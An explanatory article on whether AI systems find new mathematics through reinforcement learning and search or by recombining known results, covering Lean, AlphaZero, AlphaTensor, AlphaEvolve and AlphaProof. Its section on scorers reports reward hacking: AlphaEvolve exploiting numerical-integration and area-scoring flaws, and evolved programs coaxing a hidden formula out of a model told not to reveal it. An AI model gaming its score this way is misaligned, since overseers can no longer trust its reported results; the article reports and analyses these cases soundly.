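# Can AI discover new mathematics by reinforcement learning and self-play, or does it recombine what is already known?

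## Two ways an AI system could find new mathematics

Automated theorem proving is the use of computer programs to find proofs of mathematical statements. It goes back to the 1950s, and for most of its history the programs re-proved what mathematicians already knew, with a few exceptions, such as the Robbins conjecture, an open problem in algebra that a program settled in 1996. Systems that use neural networks have since gone much further. In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge released an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are spread among the whole numbers.

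Such results have two main explanations. One is that the system learned to find them by trial and error, with a program scoring each attempt and the system perhaps setting its own exercises, much as a chess program can become strong by playing itself. The other is that the system absorbed most of what mathematicians have published and now searches that material and combines pieces of it. The two are compatible, and most current systems do some of both. Working out how much each contributed to a given proof takes a few ideas from mathematics and machine learning.

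### Proofs, open problems and Lean

A proof is a finite chain of statements, each of which follows logically from earlier statements, axioms (agreed starting assumptions) or theorems already proved. For example, if m and n are whole numbers and n is even, then n = 2k for some whole number k. So m × n = 2 × (m × k), which is twice a whole number and therefore even.

A problem is open when nobody has proved or disproved the statement. In practice, mathematicians call it open when the people who work on it know of no solution. Nobody can read the whole literature, so it may already contain one.

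Mathematicians mostly check proofs by reading them. Lean offers another way. It is a programming language, which Leo de Moura introduced in 2013 at Microsoft, and in it a person or a program can write a proof so that a computer checks every step. Here is a complete theorem in Lean:

```
theorem one_plus_one : 1 + 1 = 2 := by
  rfl
```

The word after `theorem` is the theorem's name. The statement is between the colon and `:=`, and the proof comes after `by`. This proof is a single instruction, `rfl` (short for reflexivity), which works when both sides of an equation compute to the same thing. Lean's reference manual also shows an attempt to prove the false statement `1 ≠ 1` with an automatic instruction, which produces an error message.

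Whatever software produces a proof, the proof must end up in a form that a small program called the kernel can check. *Type Checking in Lean 4* explains that nothing outside the kernel needs to be trusted for this purpose. A language model that writes nonsense nine times out of ten is therefore still a good source of proofs, because the kernel rejects the nonsense. Kernels can have bugs, and in 2026 AI models became very good at finding them. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) describes how Lean's developers responded with more independent checkers, 36 of them by December, and some that come with a proof of their own correctness.

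The kernel cannot check that a statement means what its author intended. A post on the mathematics blog Xena, *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right and compiles: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n at least 3, aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ. Lean's natural numbers include 0, so a = b = c = 0 is a counterexample. This mistake is harmless because no proof of the false statement will compile. A mistake that made the statement too easy would be worse, because Lean would accept a valid proof of the wrong theorem. Volunteers checking the proof of the Riemann hypothesis therefore used two independent tools to compare its final statement with the standard version that experts had vetted, according to the Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

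Formalization, the translation of ordinary mathematical prose into a language such as Lean, used to be slow. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, estimates that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, on the densest packing of spheres, took about 20 years of human work. In 2026 Anthropic's AI formalized Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, with a proof 13 million lines long. Much of the groundwork was already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of nearly 300,000 theorems that any new proof can cite.

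### Pretraining and reinforcement learning

A language model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a great many adjustable numbers. In pretraining, the first stage of training, the network receives a stretch of human writing and outputs a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The training procedure then adjusts the numbers slightly to raise the probability of the token that really came next. Enormous numbers of repetitions produce a base model, which can continue a proof roughly as a mathematician might have. It learned to do this from text that mathematicians wrote. Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the age of AI*, points out that AI's success in mathematics depends on theories that people spent centuries building and rebuilding.

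Reinforcement learning instead scores a system's attempts and makes it more likely to repeat those that score well. A successful attempt need not be something a person has already written down, so this method could produce new mathematics. However, training can only reinforce steps the system sometimes tries, because untried steps receive no score.

Scoring is expensive in most subjects because a person has to judge the essay or the diagnosis. In mathematics, a program can score the work by matching the final answer against the known one or by running a proof checker. This kind of score is called a verifiable reward. Matching answers is less strict, since bad reasoning can produce the right number, whereas a proof checker examines every step. With either method, training reinforces whatever scores well, including tricks that exploit a flaw in the checker. But as of December 2026, Breitner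 had not seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in the Lean proof checker unless somebody had asked it to.

An early experiment used both stages. Polu, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Formal Mathematics Statement Curriculum Learning*, pretrained a model on 300 billion tokens of web text and then on 72 billion tokens from a more mathematical collection. After some training on human proofs in Lean, the model attempted about 25,000 statements from Mathlib. The researchers kept the proofs that Lean accepted, trained the model on them and repeated the cycle. Over eight rounds, the share of held-out Mathlib statements that the model could prove in one attempt rose from 56.3% to 62.6%. Using the same computing power for more attempts, without retraining, gave much worse results. People had already proved all of these statements, so the gain is evidence that the model got better at proving, but it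 is little evidence about discovery.

### Self-play, and what mathematics lacks

Board games have shown most clearly that a system can learn by trial and error without human examples. The first version of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, learned from databases of human games (*Learning to Play*, 2026). Its successor AlphaZero was given only the rules. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), Silver, Hubert and colleagues started it with random settings and had it play both sides of every game. At each turn it searched through possible continuations, guided by its neural network, and picked a move. Each game was scored +1 for a win, 0 for a draw or −1 for a loss. Training then moved the network's forecast of the result closer to the actual result, and its first choice of moves closer to the moves the search had preferred. The updated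 network played the next games.

AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, a champion chess program far stronger than any person, after four hours of training, though it used about 5,000 specialised processors to generate games. In a 100-game match against Stockfish, it won 28, drew 72 and lost none. It also overtook the strongest shogi program in under two hours.

Theorem proving looks like a natural next step because, as *Designing Game of Theorems* (2019) observes, it shares with Go a definite procedure for settling the result. But it has no opponent. Polu and colleagues argue that the key role of self-play is to supply a curriculum that nobody had to design. Both sides of AlphaZero's games used the same network, so they were evenly matched, and the opponent improved as the program did. A prover instead faces a fixed set of statements. If its only exercise were the Riemann hypothesis, every attempt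 would fail and it would learn nothing. It would also learn nothing from a thousand variants of 1 + 1 = 2, because every attempt would succeed. Useful problems lie in a narrow band between these extremes, and the band moves as the prover improves. Polu and colleagues got around this by supplying statements of widely varied difficulty themselves.

Another approach is to have one part of the system, the conjecturer, write problems for another part, the solver. *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms* (2026) notes that the two parts cooperate in unequal roles, unlike the rivals in a game. In one such system, the conjecturer is trained to propose theorems that the current solver can barely prove.

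Mathematics poses two further difficulties that chess does not. First, a chess position allows a few dozen legal moves, while a step in a proof can bring in any formula. Second, the rules of chess define a win, but a proof checker accepts any valid proof, whether the theorem is trivial or great, so someone or something has to decide which statements are worth proving.

### A scale of recombination

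Recombination means solving a problem by combining published results, techniques or computations in a new way. Whether a proof "merely recombines" depends on how hard it was to combine the known material. A four-step scale, with examples from human mathematics at each step, makes this easier to discuss.

1. Retrieving an existing solution. Gauss asked which of a certain family of number systems allow only one way of factorizing a number into primes. Kurt Heegner published an answer in 1952, but other mathematicians thought his proof had a serious gap and went on treating the problem as open. In the late 1960s Harold Stark, who had by then found a proof of his own, went back to Heegner's and showed that it was essentially right.

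2. Applying a known technique to a new problem. Euclid showed that the primes never run out by multiplying together any finite list of them and adding 1: no prime on the list divides the result. Nearly the same trick works for primes that leave remainder 3 when divided by 4. Multiply any finite list of them together, multiply by 4 and subtract 1. The result leaves remainder 3, so its prime factors cannot all leave remainder 1, and the one that leaves remainder 3 cannot be on the list.

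3. Joining techniques from distant fields. In the 1950s nobody could prove that endless tosses of a fair coin and endless rolls of a fair three-sided die were different processes, and not one process under two descriptions. Kolmogorov and Sinai took entropy, a measure of disorder from physics, and redefined it so that it applied to abstract processes and stayed the same under any redescription. The coin has entropy log 2 and the die log 3, so they differ.

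4. Introducing a new technique or concept. By 1824 Abel had shown that no general formula built from roots solves every equation of the fifth degree, which left open why some of them do have such solutions. Galois attached to each equation a group, a collection of rearrangements of its solutions, and proved that the structure of the group decides the matter. Group theory grew out of this.

Recombination proper covers applying and joining, which is more than retrieval but less than forming a new concept. These categories are not sharply separated. Kolmogorov and Sinai, for example, had to redefine entropy before they could use it, and one could fairly call their definition a new concept. *Assessing LLMs' mathematical abilities requires understanding the various mechanisms of mathematical creativity* (Gangloff, 2026) discusses both entropy and Galois's groups, and argues that current systems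 recombine and search, which would make them unable in principle to produce a new kind of concept. Gangloff calls the premise a conjecture from an observed pattern. The pattern is based largely on programs that search for an object of a type the problem already specifies, such as a better matrix-multiplication algorithm. It is less clear that it carries over to language models, which can write any definition.

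Since every proof uses earlier results, novelty is a matter of degree. In *What the Machine Invented*, Xie (2026) graded the devices in AI-written proofs that OpenAI had released. A device earned the top grade, "new", if it had no precedent in the literature examined, "even though its parts are classical". The degree of novelty is hard to measure. According to *Beyond Correctness* (2026), absence from Mathlib is a poor test because it counts as new both trivial theorems and published results that nobody has formalized. In *PriorProof*, Somani (2026) had a program list the earlier results that a Lean proof depends on and score how unusual the list was for its date. The score agreed with the majority of three human raters on 53 of 76 pairs of proofs, about 70%, where guessing would give half. Even a perfect score of this kind would not settle whether AI discovers or recombines, because a step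 can recombine known results and still be one that no mathematician had seen (*Proof Perplexity*, 2026).

### How a system trained and what its proof contains

Whether a system's ability came from pretraining or reinforcement learning is a separate question from which parts of its proof were already in print, though people often confuse the two. A system that learns from scratch can still arrive at familiar content. AlphaZero trained without human games, yet during training it independently found the twelve most popular human chess openings. Learning from existing work can also lead to something new, as when Galois learned algebra from other people's books and produced mathematics that was in none of them.

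A language model trained with reinforcement learning may still have taken its key lemma from a paper it saw in pretraining. AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's Lean prover, went through both stages, for example. And even if every lemma of an AI proof is already in print, the base model might not have been able to write that proof, because reinforcement learning may have added the skill of knowing which lemmas to combine. Researchers have to compare versions of one model, with and without a given training stage, to find out what that stage contributed. Whether the proof contains new mathematics is a separate question, and someone who knows the field has to check the proof against the literature to answer it.

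Public announcements seldom supply either. Tao complains that companies announce successes and keep quiet about failures, and that they often leave out the number of attempts, the amount of human help and the overlap with earlier work. Four questions recover most of what is missing, and each case below faces all of them:

- Who chose the problem? A system that picks its own target has done something that a system with an assigned target has not.
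- What checked the answer? It may have been a proof checker, an exact calculation or human referees, and with a proof checker somebody must also have checked the statement.
- What came from the literature? This places the result on the scale from retrieval to a new concept.
- What did people do? They may have supplied hints, broken the problem into parts, picked the best of many attempts or rewritten the proof.

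The First Proof project, which Tao cites as an independent assessment, tested four AI systems on ten research problems from a range of fields. Working mathematicians chose problems they had solved but whose solutions they had never posted online. Expert referees graded the results, and for seven of the ten problems at least one system produced a proof that was flawless or needed only minor revision. Computing costs ran from tens to hundreds of dollars per problem. Because the systems had no online solutions to retrieve, the seven successes belong at least at the second step of the scale. How much higher they belong depends on how far each proof departs from published techniques.

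## Matrix multiplication: searching for algorithms against an exact score

A matrix is a rectangular grid of numbers. Computers multiply matrices constantly, to draw graphics, simulate physics and run neural networks. Finding methods for multiplying them suits reinforcement learning unusually well, because each method can be scored by the number of ordinary multiplications it needs, and a short program can check exactly whether it is correct.

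### Strassen's trick

The textbook way to multiply two 2×2 matrices A and B computes each entry of the product C from two multiplications:

```
c11 = a11·b11 + a12·b21      c12 = a11·b12 + a12·b22
c21 = a21·b11 + a22·b21      c22 = a21·b12 + a22·b22
```

That makes eight multiplications. In 1969 the German mathematician Volker Strassen published a way to do it with seven:

```
m1 = (a11 + a22)·(b11 + b22)      c11 = m1 + m4 − m5 + m7
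m2 = (a21 + a22)·b11              c12 = m3 + m5
m3 = a11·(b12 − b22)              c21 = m2 + m4
m4 = a22·(b21 − b11)              c22 = m1 − m2 + m3 + m6
m5 = (a11 + a12)·b22
m6 = (a21 − a11)·(b11 + b12)
m7 = (a12 − a22)·(b21 + b22)
```

For example, m3 + m5 equals a11·b12 − a11·b22 + a11·b22 + a12·b22. The middle terms cancel and leave the textbook formula for c12.

Strassen's algorithm multiplies two 2×2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight, but it uses 18 additions and subtractions instead of 4. This helps with large matrices because the entries can themselves be matrices, and multiplying large blocks takes far more work than adding them. If each large matrix is cut into four blocks, the seven products become seven smaller matrix multiplications, to which the same method applies again. When the method is repeated all the way down, the work for N×N matrices grows roughly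 as N^2.81 instead of N^3. For 4×4 matrices, two rounds take 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications instead of 64.

The repetition works only because every product keeps its A-part on the left and its B-part on the right. Blocks, unlike numbers, usually give a different product when multiplied in the opposite order.

### Breaking up a tensor as a one-player game

The search for such tricks can be described geometrically. For 2×2 matrices, it starts with a 4×4×4 grid of cells, with one direction for the entries of A, one for B and one for C. A cell contains a 1 if the textbook formula for its entry of C includes the product of its entries of A and B, and a 0 otherwise. The grid is a tensor (a matrix with three directions instead of two), and it contains eight 1s.

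In the simplest kind of tensor, the value in each cell is the product of one number from each of three lists. Strassen's m2 is a piece of this kind. With the entries in the order 11, 12, 21, 22, its lists are (0, 0, 1, 1) for a21 + a22, (1, 0, 0, 0) for b11, and (0, 0, 1, −1), because m2 is added to c21 and subtracted from c22. Each piece takes one multiplication, however many additions it involves. Any set of pieces that adds up exactly to the full tensor is therefore a correct algorithm, and Strassen's is a set of seven. Mathematicians call the smallest possible number of pieces the tensor's rank. Nobody knows the rank even for 3×3 matrices, where the best known scheme has had 23 pieces since 1976.

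Fawzi, Balog and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering faster matrix multiplication algorithms with reinforcement learning*, turned the search into a single-player game called TensorGame. The board starts as the matrix multiplication tensor. On each move, the player chooses three lists of numbers, which define a piece to subtract from the board. The aim is to reach all zeros in as few moves as possible, so the player loses one point per move. A player who runs out of moves also loses points equal to an upper bound on the number of pieces still needed, so boards that need fewer further pieces generally score better. If the board reaches zero, the moves form a correct algorithm that needs no further check.

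Researchers at DeepMind built AlphaTensor, a player based on AlphaZero. In most interesting cases, TensorGame offers more than a trillion moves at each step, so AlphaTensor's neural network samples promising moves instead of scoring them all. The researchers restricted the entries of the lists to a few small whole numbers, such as −2 to 2, which kept the arithmetic exact but ruled out any algorithm that needs other numbers.

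AlphaTensor trained on its own games, as AlphaZero did, and on 5 million synthetic examples. Decomposing a tensor is hard, but adding up randomly chosen pieces produces a tensor whose decomposition is already known, and the synthetic examples were made this way. Combining them with self-play worked substantially better than either kind of training alone, even though random tensors have different properties from the ones that describe matrix multiplication. Unlike a chess opponent, the synthetic examples did not adapt as AlphaTensor improved.

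To add variety, AlphaTensor also rewrote the target tensor in about 100,000 different coordinate systems and played all the versions in parallel. A solution in any of them converts back into a solution of the original. One network learned all matrix sizes up to 5×5 together, and training took a week.

### What AlphaTensor found

AlphaTensor rediscovered Strassen's algorithm and the 23-multiplication scheme for 3×3 matrices. It then broke several records. For a 4×5 matrix times a 5×5 matrix, it found a scheme with 76 multiplications, down from 80. For 4×4 matrices, it found one with 47 instead of 49, but only in arithmetic modulo 2, where the numbers are 0 and 1 and 1 + 1 = 0. Terms that cancel there may not cancel for ordinary numbers. In ordinary arithmetic, AlphaTensor did not improve on 49, although it found more than 14,000 nonequivalent schemes with 49 multiplications.

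People chose the problem, translated it into a game and designed AlphaTensor's network, but its training data contained no human-designed algorithms. The 47-multiplication scheme it found had not been published before, and exact arithmetic confirmed that it is correct. AlphaTensor is therefore a clear example of reinforcement learning producing new mathematics without human examples to imitate, though only for one narrow type of object.

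People also turned some of AlphaTensor's output into more general results. In one experiment, AlphaTensor found algorithms for multiplying small skew-symmetric matrices, in which each entry is minus its mirror image across the diagonal, by a vector. Fawzi and colleagues noticed a pattern in these algorithms, extended it to every size n and proved that it always works. The general algorithm uses about n²/2 multiplications, where earlier methods used about n².

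AlphaTensor set a record of 96 multiplications for 5×5 matrices in two-element arithmetic, but within days the mathematicians Manuel Kauers and Jakob Moosbauer had a scheme with 95. They then developed the flip graph method, which uses no neural network. *GPU-Accelerated Search for Fast Matrix Multiplication over F₂* (2026) describes its basic move, a flip. A flip starts with two multiplications that share their left factor: x·y, which is added to one set of outputs, and x·z, which is added to another. It replaces them with x·y, now added to both sets, and x·(z − y), added to the second. The outputs don't change, so the new scheme is also correct. A computer makes millions of random flips, and occasionally a term becomes zero or two terms merge, which saves a multiplication.

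So a simple random walk that starts from a correct scheme can compete with a trained player. This weakens the case that learning was necessary for these records, though AlphaTensor did set them first.

### Evolving programs instead of training a network

DeepMind's next two systems replaced reinforcement learning with evolutionary search, in which a program repeatedly alters candidate solutions and keeps those that score best. Older versions of evolutionary search altered candidates by hand-written rules. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) introduced FunSearch, which uses a pretrained language model to make the changes. Its best-known result concerned cap sets, which are collections of points in a grid with three positions along each axis, with no three points in a line. In eight dimensions, the largest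 known cap set had 496 points, and FunSearch found one with 512.

FunSearch prompted the model for a short program that generates the points, rather than for the points themselves. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) explain that this helps because many of the best mathematical objects have short descriptions in code, while the mediocre ones on which an ordinary search gets stuck often have none.

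AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind (2025) announced in May 2025, is a larger version. FunSearch evolved a single function of 10 to 20 lines and needed millions of samples from a small model. AlphaEvolve evolves whole files of hundreds of lines, and thousands of samples from a stronger model are enough. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe the loop. The user first supplies a scoring program, a simple starting program and a description of the task. Then:

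1. A controller draws one earlier program from a database to serve as the parent, and a few others as inspiration.
2. It assembles a prompt from these programs, their scores, the task description and any advice or literature the user has added.
3. A language model, in this case one of two versions of Google's Gemini 2.0, replies with an edit: passages of the old code and their replacements.
4. The controller applies the edit, which produces a child program.
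5. The scoring program runs the child, on small tests first, so that bad programs fail cheaply.
6. The database stores the child with its score. It keeps a varied population and not only the current leader, because a weaker program may contain an idea that is useful later.

Then the loop starts again. The language model stays the same throughout, so progress accumulates only in the database. Novikov and colleagues found that results got markedly worse when every prompt contained the same initial program, and also when a single small model replaced the pair. Success thus depended both on the search and on what the model had learned in training.

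For most mathematical problems, the evolved program is itself a search method, which gets a fixed time, such as 1,000 seconds, to improve on the best object found so far. One slow reply from the language model can therefore start millions of quick trials.

### Forty-eight multiplications

For matrix multiplication, AlphaEvolve started from a standard numerical method that fills a fixed number of pieces with random numbers, measures how far their sum is from the target tensor, and adjusts the numbers to shrink the gap. The scoring program ran each evolved version from many random starts and rounded every number to the nearest integer or half-integer so that it could check the result exactly. It recorded the fewest pieces each version achieved and how often the version achieved that number. The frequency let the search measure improvement even when the fewest pieces stayed the same.

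After 15 successive edits, the program found a way to multiply 4×4 matrices of complex numbers (numbers that may include the square root of −1) with 48 multiplications. The edits added random noise, a penalty for large values, a pull toward whole and half numbers, and a different rule for updating the numbers. The method was new, but the program that found it was a new combination of known machine learning techniques, which puts the program at the second step of the scale from retrieval to new concepts.

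The size of the advance depends on the comparison. AlphaTensor's 47-multiplication method works only in arithmetic modulo 2, while Strassen's 49 works in every kind of arithmetic. Novikov and colleagues point out that methods with fewer than 49 multiplications already existed for 4×4 matrices of numbers, but these can't be applied repeatedly to blocks because they rely on xy = yx, which generally fails for matrices. AlphaEvolve's 48 was the first improvement in 56 years among methods that work on blocks and in arithmetic that includes the ordinary numbers. It improved the record for 14 matrix sizes, including 4×5 times 5×6, where it cut the count from 93 to 90. For 5×5 matrices it only tied the record of 93, which a flip-graph search had set earlier in 2025.

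Other researchers soon improved the 48-multiplication algorithm. Within about a month, *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications* (2025) removed the complex numbers but introduced divisions by numbers such as 4 and 8. *A more accurate rational non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices* (2026) reduced the rounding errors. The remaining obstacle is the number of additions. *Fast matrix multiplication via recursive ⟨4x4x4:48⟩ algorithms into practice* (2026) reports that one rational version has 1,072 non-zero coefficients, 368 of which are not 1 or −1, and searches for equivalent versions that need less arithmetic.

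By 2026, flip graph searches that used no language model were setting many of the records. In June, *Meta Flip Graph meets Serendipitous Product* (Perminov, 2026) covered all 680 formats with dimensions up to 16 and improved 207 of them. It also added 23 schemes that beat Strassen's growth rate, bringing the total to 52. The record for 3×3 is still 23 multiplications. *So Many Ways to Multiply 3×3 Matrices* (2026) collects many 23-multiplication schemes, and the recent work it cites tries to reduce the number of additions, with schemes that need 60, 58, 56, 55 and 52.

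### Sixty-seven problems

AlphaEvolve's method might simply happen to suit matrix multiplication, so Novikov and colleagues also tried it on more than 50 other problems in their white paper. It matched the best known construction in about 75% of them and beat it in about 20%. The external mathematicians Javier Gómez-Serrano and Terence Tao suggested most of the problems where it set a record and advised on how to pose them.

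Those two, with Bogdan Georgiev and Adam Zsolt Wagner, then published the longer study, which covers 67 problems, both solved and unsolved. AlphaEvolve matched the best known result in most cases and improved it in several. Unusually for this field, the study also reports failures, including problems the team tried only briefly.

Many of the gains are small. In 11 dimensions, AlphaEvolve arranged 593 unit spheres around a central one, all touching it, where the record had been 592. Some gains are larger. In a problem about sums and differences of whole numbers, AlphaEvolve used a set of 54,265 integers to raise a lower bound from 1.14465 to 1.1584. Mathematicians then raised it to 1.173077 with methods closer to earlier human ones. On one inequality, two mathematicians improved AlphaEvolve's bound of 0.8962 to 0.901564, and a longer AlphaEvolve run then reached 0.961.

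Pretraining evidently helped AlphaEvolve's language model recognise one problem whose answer was already known. The task was to find the function that makes the Hausdorff–Young inequality, a classical result about waves, as tight as possible, and the answer is the bell curve. An ordinary numerical search would return a jagged approximation, but AlphaEvolve wrote down the bell curve itself, either at once or after one or two rounds. On the Hardy–Littlewood maximal inequality, the model apparently did not connect the score with the published solution. The search reached 1.5080, and about 1.533 with hints from an earlier paper, while the true value is about 1.5675.

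People also supplied a good deal of mathematics. In one problem about sets of whole numbers, AlphaEvolve could not lower the record of 2.6571 until the researchers gave it code for a known construction. It then reached 2.6390. In another, it had to choose as many points as possible in a 64×64 grid so that no three form an isosceles triangle. Earlier researchers had found 110 points and suspected that 112 was possible, but had not managed it in months of attempts. With advice about the likely symmetry and about keeping most points near the edge, AlphaEvolve found 112 in a few days. Sometimes it found a better construction after being told only that one existed.

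Georgiev and colleagues reported that preparation took no more than a few hours per problem on average, but they found that AlphaEvolve always did much better when a specialist used it. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how experts use the system, describes months of effort to find the goals and scoring rules that steered it toward valid solutions.

AlphaEvolve's clearest failure was the Erdős discrepancy problem. The task is to write a long sequence of +1s and −1s so that, for every d, the running sum over positions d, 2d, 3d and so on stays between −2 and 2. The longest possible sequence has 1,160 terms. AlphaEvolve reached 200 on its own and 380 with a hint. The study, which tested the system on dozens of problems, concludes that AlphaEvolve excels at constructions already within reach of current mathematics, where nobody had spent the time to find the right combination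 of standard ideas, but is probably the wrong tool for problems that need a deep new insight. Finding such combinations is close to the definition of recombination.

Language models have improved a great deal since, and other teams have built similar systems. The open-source *CodeEvolve* (2025) matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on 5 of 9 benchmark problems. This suggests that much of the method's power comes from the search loop and from general language models, which anyone can use, rather than from something only Google has.

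### Scorers that reward the wrong thing

An evolutionary search can raise its score through mistakes in the scoring program. Georgiev and colleagues ran into this on their first problem, which asked for a function whose integral has a certain property. The scorer estimated the integral numerically, and AlphaEvolve kept producing highly irregular functions for which the estimate was wrong and the score impossibly high. The team later concluded that it should have allowed only step functions with steps of a fixed width.

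Another case concerned how few triangles a graph, a network of points joined by edges, can have for a given density of edges. AlphaEvolve proposed 100 graphs, each of which gave one point on a chart. The scorer joined these points with straight lines and measured the area underneath, with a smaller area scoring better. But the true boundary bulges upward in places, and a straight line across a bulge passes through values that no graph can achieve. AlphaEvolve placed its points to cut off as much of the bulges as it could, and its area was smaller than the known optimum. The researchers replaced the straight lines with a bound that provably never dips below the true curve, and the search then converged on the correct answer.

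In the strangest example, AlphaEvolve had to write programs that identify a hidden function, partly by questioning a cheap language model that had been given the function and told not to reveal it. The best programs soon specialised in questions that made the model reveal the formula, so the team limited its answers to yes or no.

In matrix multiplication, the score matches the goal, because a program can check exactly whether the pieces add up to the tensor. Most mathematical problems have no score that is both exact and quick to compute, so people have to design a substitute, and an evolutionary search will find ways to score well on it without solving the problem.

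### A better example is not a general proof

An exact score measures how good a candidate is, but not whether a better one exists. A 593-sphere arrangement proves that at least 593 spheres fit in 11 dimensions, not that 594 cannot. The best proven upper limit is 868, and AlphaEvolve had no way to lower it. Likewise, failing to find a 3×3 scheme with 22 multiplications, however long the search, does not prove that none exists. AlphaEvolve also looked for counterexamples to several famous conjectures and found none, which is at most weak evidence that they are true.

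Scores on examples of limited size can also be mistaken for a breakthrough. One problem is how few distinct sums and products a set of numbers can have at once, in arithmetic modulo a large prime. For primes around a billion, AlphaEvolve found sets that slightly beat the best known general bound. The team analysed the construction and found that it resembled a classical one by Erdős and Szemerédi, and that its advantage came from the modest size of the sets. The advantage becomes negligible as the primes grow.

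Problem 6 of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad requires both finding a construction and proving it optimal. It asks for the fewest rectangular tiles that can cover a 2025×2025 grid so that exactly one square in each row and each column is left uncovered. AlphaEvolve found an optimal tiling for every tested grid whose side length was a perfect square, and 2025 is a perfect square. The harder half of the problem is proving that no tiling uses fewer tiles, which AlphaEvolve could not attempt.

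An example found by search can sometimes lead to a theorem. The team asked AlphaEvolve for small Kakeya sets, which contain a line in every direction, in a space whose coordinates are whole numbers modulo a prime. They scored each program on many primes to favour general rules over constructions that happened to work for one prime. In three dimensions, AlphaEvolve found a rule that slightly improves the known bound for every prime that leaves remainder 1 when divided by 4. Deep Think, a Google reasoning model, derived a proof, and AlphaProof translated it into Lean.

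In four dimensions, the new rule matched a published construction almost everywhere, although nobody had given AlphaEvolve the paper. Deep Think's proof for this case used elliptic curves, a much-studied family of cubic curves. The proof was too difficult for AlphaProof, so the researchers checked it by hand.

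## AlphaProof: reinforcement learning with a proof checker

Google DeepMind built AlphaProof to find proofs, though its part in the Kakeya result was to translate one. It applies AlphaZero's method to theorem proving, with the proof checker Lean in place of the rules of chess. The company announced it in July 2024, after it solved three problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading contest for school students. Hubert, Mehta and colleagues described the method in *Nature* in November 2025. AlphaEvolve needs a new scoring program for each problem, but Lean can check proofs of any statement it can express, so AlphaProof could practise on millions of different problems.

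### Proof steps as moves

People usually write Lean proofs as a series of instructions, or tactics. After each tactic, Lean displays what remains to be proved and what the proof may assume. Suppose the theorem is that n² + n is even for every natural number n. Once a first tactic has introduced n, the display reads:

```
n : ℕ
⊢ 2 ∣ n * n + n
```

The first line gives n as a natural number, and the goal, that 2 divides n × n + n, comes after the `⊢`. The tactic `rcases Nat.even_or_odd n with h | h` applies a Mathlib theorem that every natural number is even or odd. Lean then displays two goals:

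```
case inl
n : ℕ
h : Even n
⊢ 2 ∣ n * n + n

case inr
n : ℕ
h : Odd n
⊢ 2 ∣ n * n + n
```

AlphaProof treats such a display as a board position and a tactic as a move (Chen and Jiang, 2026, *Lectures on AI for Mathematics*). A move can be any string of text, and Lean rejects the strings that make no sense. Every tactic subtracts one point from the score, much as every move did in TensorGame, so shorter proofs score better.

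AlphaProof's neural network reads the display and produces a set of suggested tactics, each with a probability, and an estimate of the points still to be lost before the proof is finished. An estimate near 0 means that the end is close, and a large negative estimate means a long way to go or a dead end. *AI for Mathematics* (2026) gives the network's size as 3 billion adjustable numbers, which is small compared with the general language models of the same period.

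### Why every branch counts

The network's first suggestion is often wrong, so AlphaProof searches. It builds a tree of positions, starting from the theorem, and repeatedly follows a path down the tree. At each position it favours tactics that have led to promising positions, that the network rated as likely, or that it has seldom tried. At the edge of the tree, the network suggests several new tactics, Lean runs them, and each one that works adds a position. AlphaProof then uses the network's estimate for the new position to update the rating of every tactic that led there.

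At most points in the search tree, only one tactic has to lead to a proof, but when a tactic splits the goal, every resulting goal has to be proved. For example, a proof that n² + n is even for even n doesn't cover odd n, and Lean will not accept the theorem until both cases are proved. Chess is similar, because a player needs only one good move, but that move has to hold up against every reply.

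AlphaProof therefore gives a split goal the value of its worst branch. If the network estimates the even case at −3 and the odd case at −6, the split is worth −6. The tactic that produced the split is worth −7, because each tactic subtracts a point. Induction would also produce two goals, one for n = 0 and one for the step from n to n + 1. If the network estimates these at −1 and −4, induction is worth −5, so AlphaProof searches it more. Averaging the branches could hide a hopeless branch behind an easy one. Within a split, AlphaProof first searches the branch that looks hardest.

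### A start on human proofs

AlphaZero could start with random moves because the rules of chess determine which moves are legal. A random string of text is almost never a valid tactic, so a prover that started with random text would almost always fail and learn almost nothing.

DeepMind dealt with this in two stages. According to *AI for Mathematics*, the network first trained on 300 billion tokens of text, then on 300,000 pairs, each consisting of a Lean position and the tactic a human proof used there. *AlphaProof Paper*, domrigby's notes on a blog post by the co-author Julian Schrittwieser, adds that the first-stage text was only mathematics and code, and that the network learned to fill in missing passages as well as to predict the next token. After the second stage, the network could imitate the ordinary steps of people who write Lean.

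### Eighty million exercises

The next obstacle was a shortage of problems written in Lean. Far more mathematics existed in prose, and translating it by hand is slow. DeepMind fine-tuned a version of its language model Gemini to do the translation, using examples that each contained a problem in prose, the reasoning behind the translation and the Lean statement. The model translated about 1 million problems, from middle-school exercises to Olympiad questions, each in many different ways, producing about 80 million Lean statements.

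Many of these translations were wrong, but this hardly mattered for training. For example, the identity (n − 1) + 1 = n becomes false in Lean if the translator makes n a natural number. Lean's natural numbers have no negatives, so 0 − 1 comes out as 0, and the left side is 1 when n is 0. AlphaProof tried to disprove statements as well as prove them, so it could still train on the bad translation by disproving it.

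During training, a component that Chen and Jiang call the matcher assigned statements to many copies of the prover running in parallel. It gave priority to statements that no copy had yet solved and to those that the copies solved only some of the time. When attempts on a statement kept failing, it allowed a longer search. Training on each proof or disproof that Lean accepted made the tactics in it more probable and moved the difficulty estimates toward the actual number of steps. According to domrigby's notes, searches were short at first and grew gradually, to avoid wasting computation on impossible statements early in training.

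This solves the problem that Polu and colleagues faced in 2022, when they supplied statements of varied difficulty by hand. With 80 million statements, some are always at the limit of what the prover can do, and the matcher finds them by trial and error.

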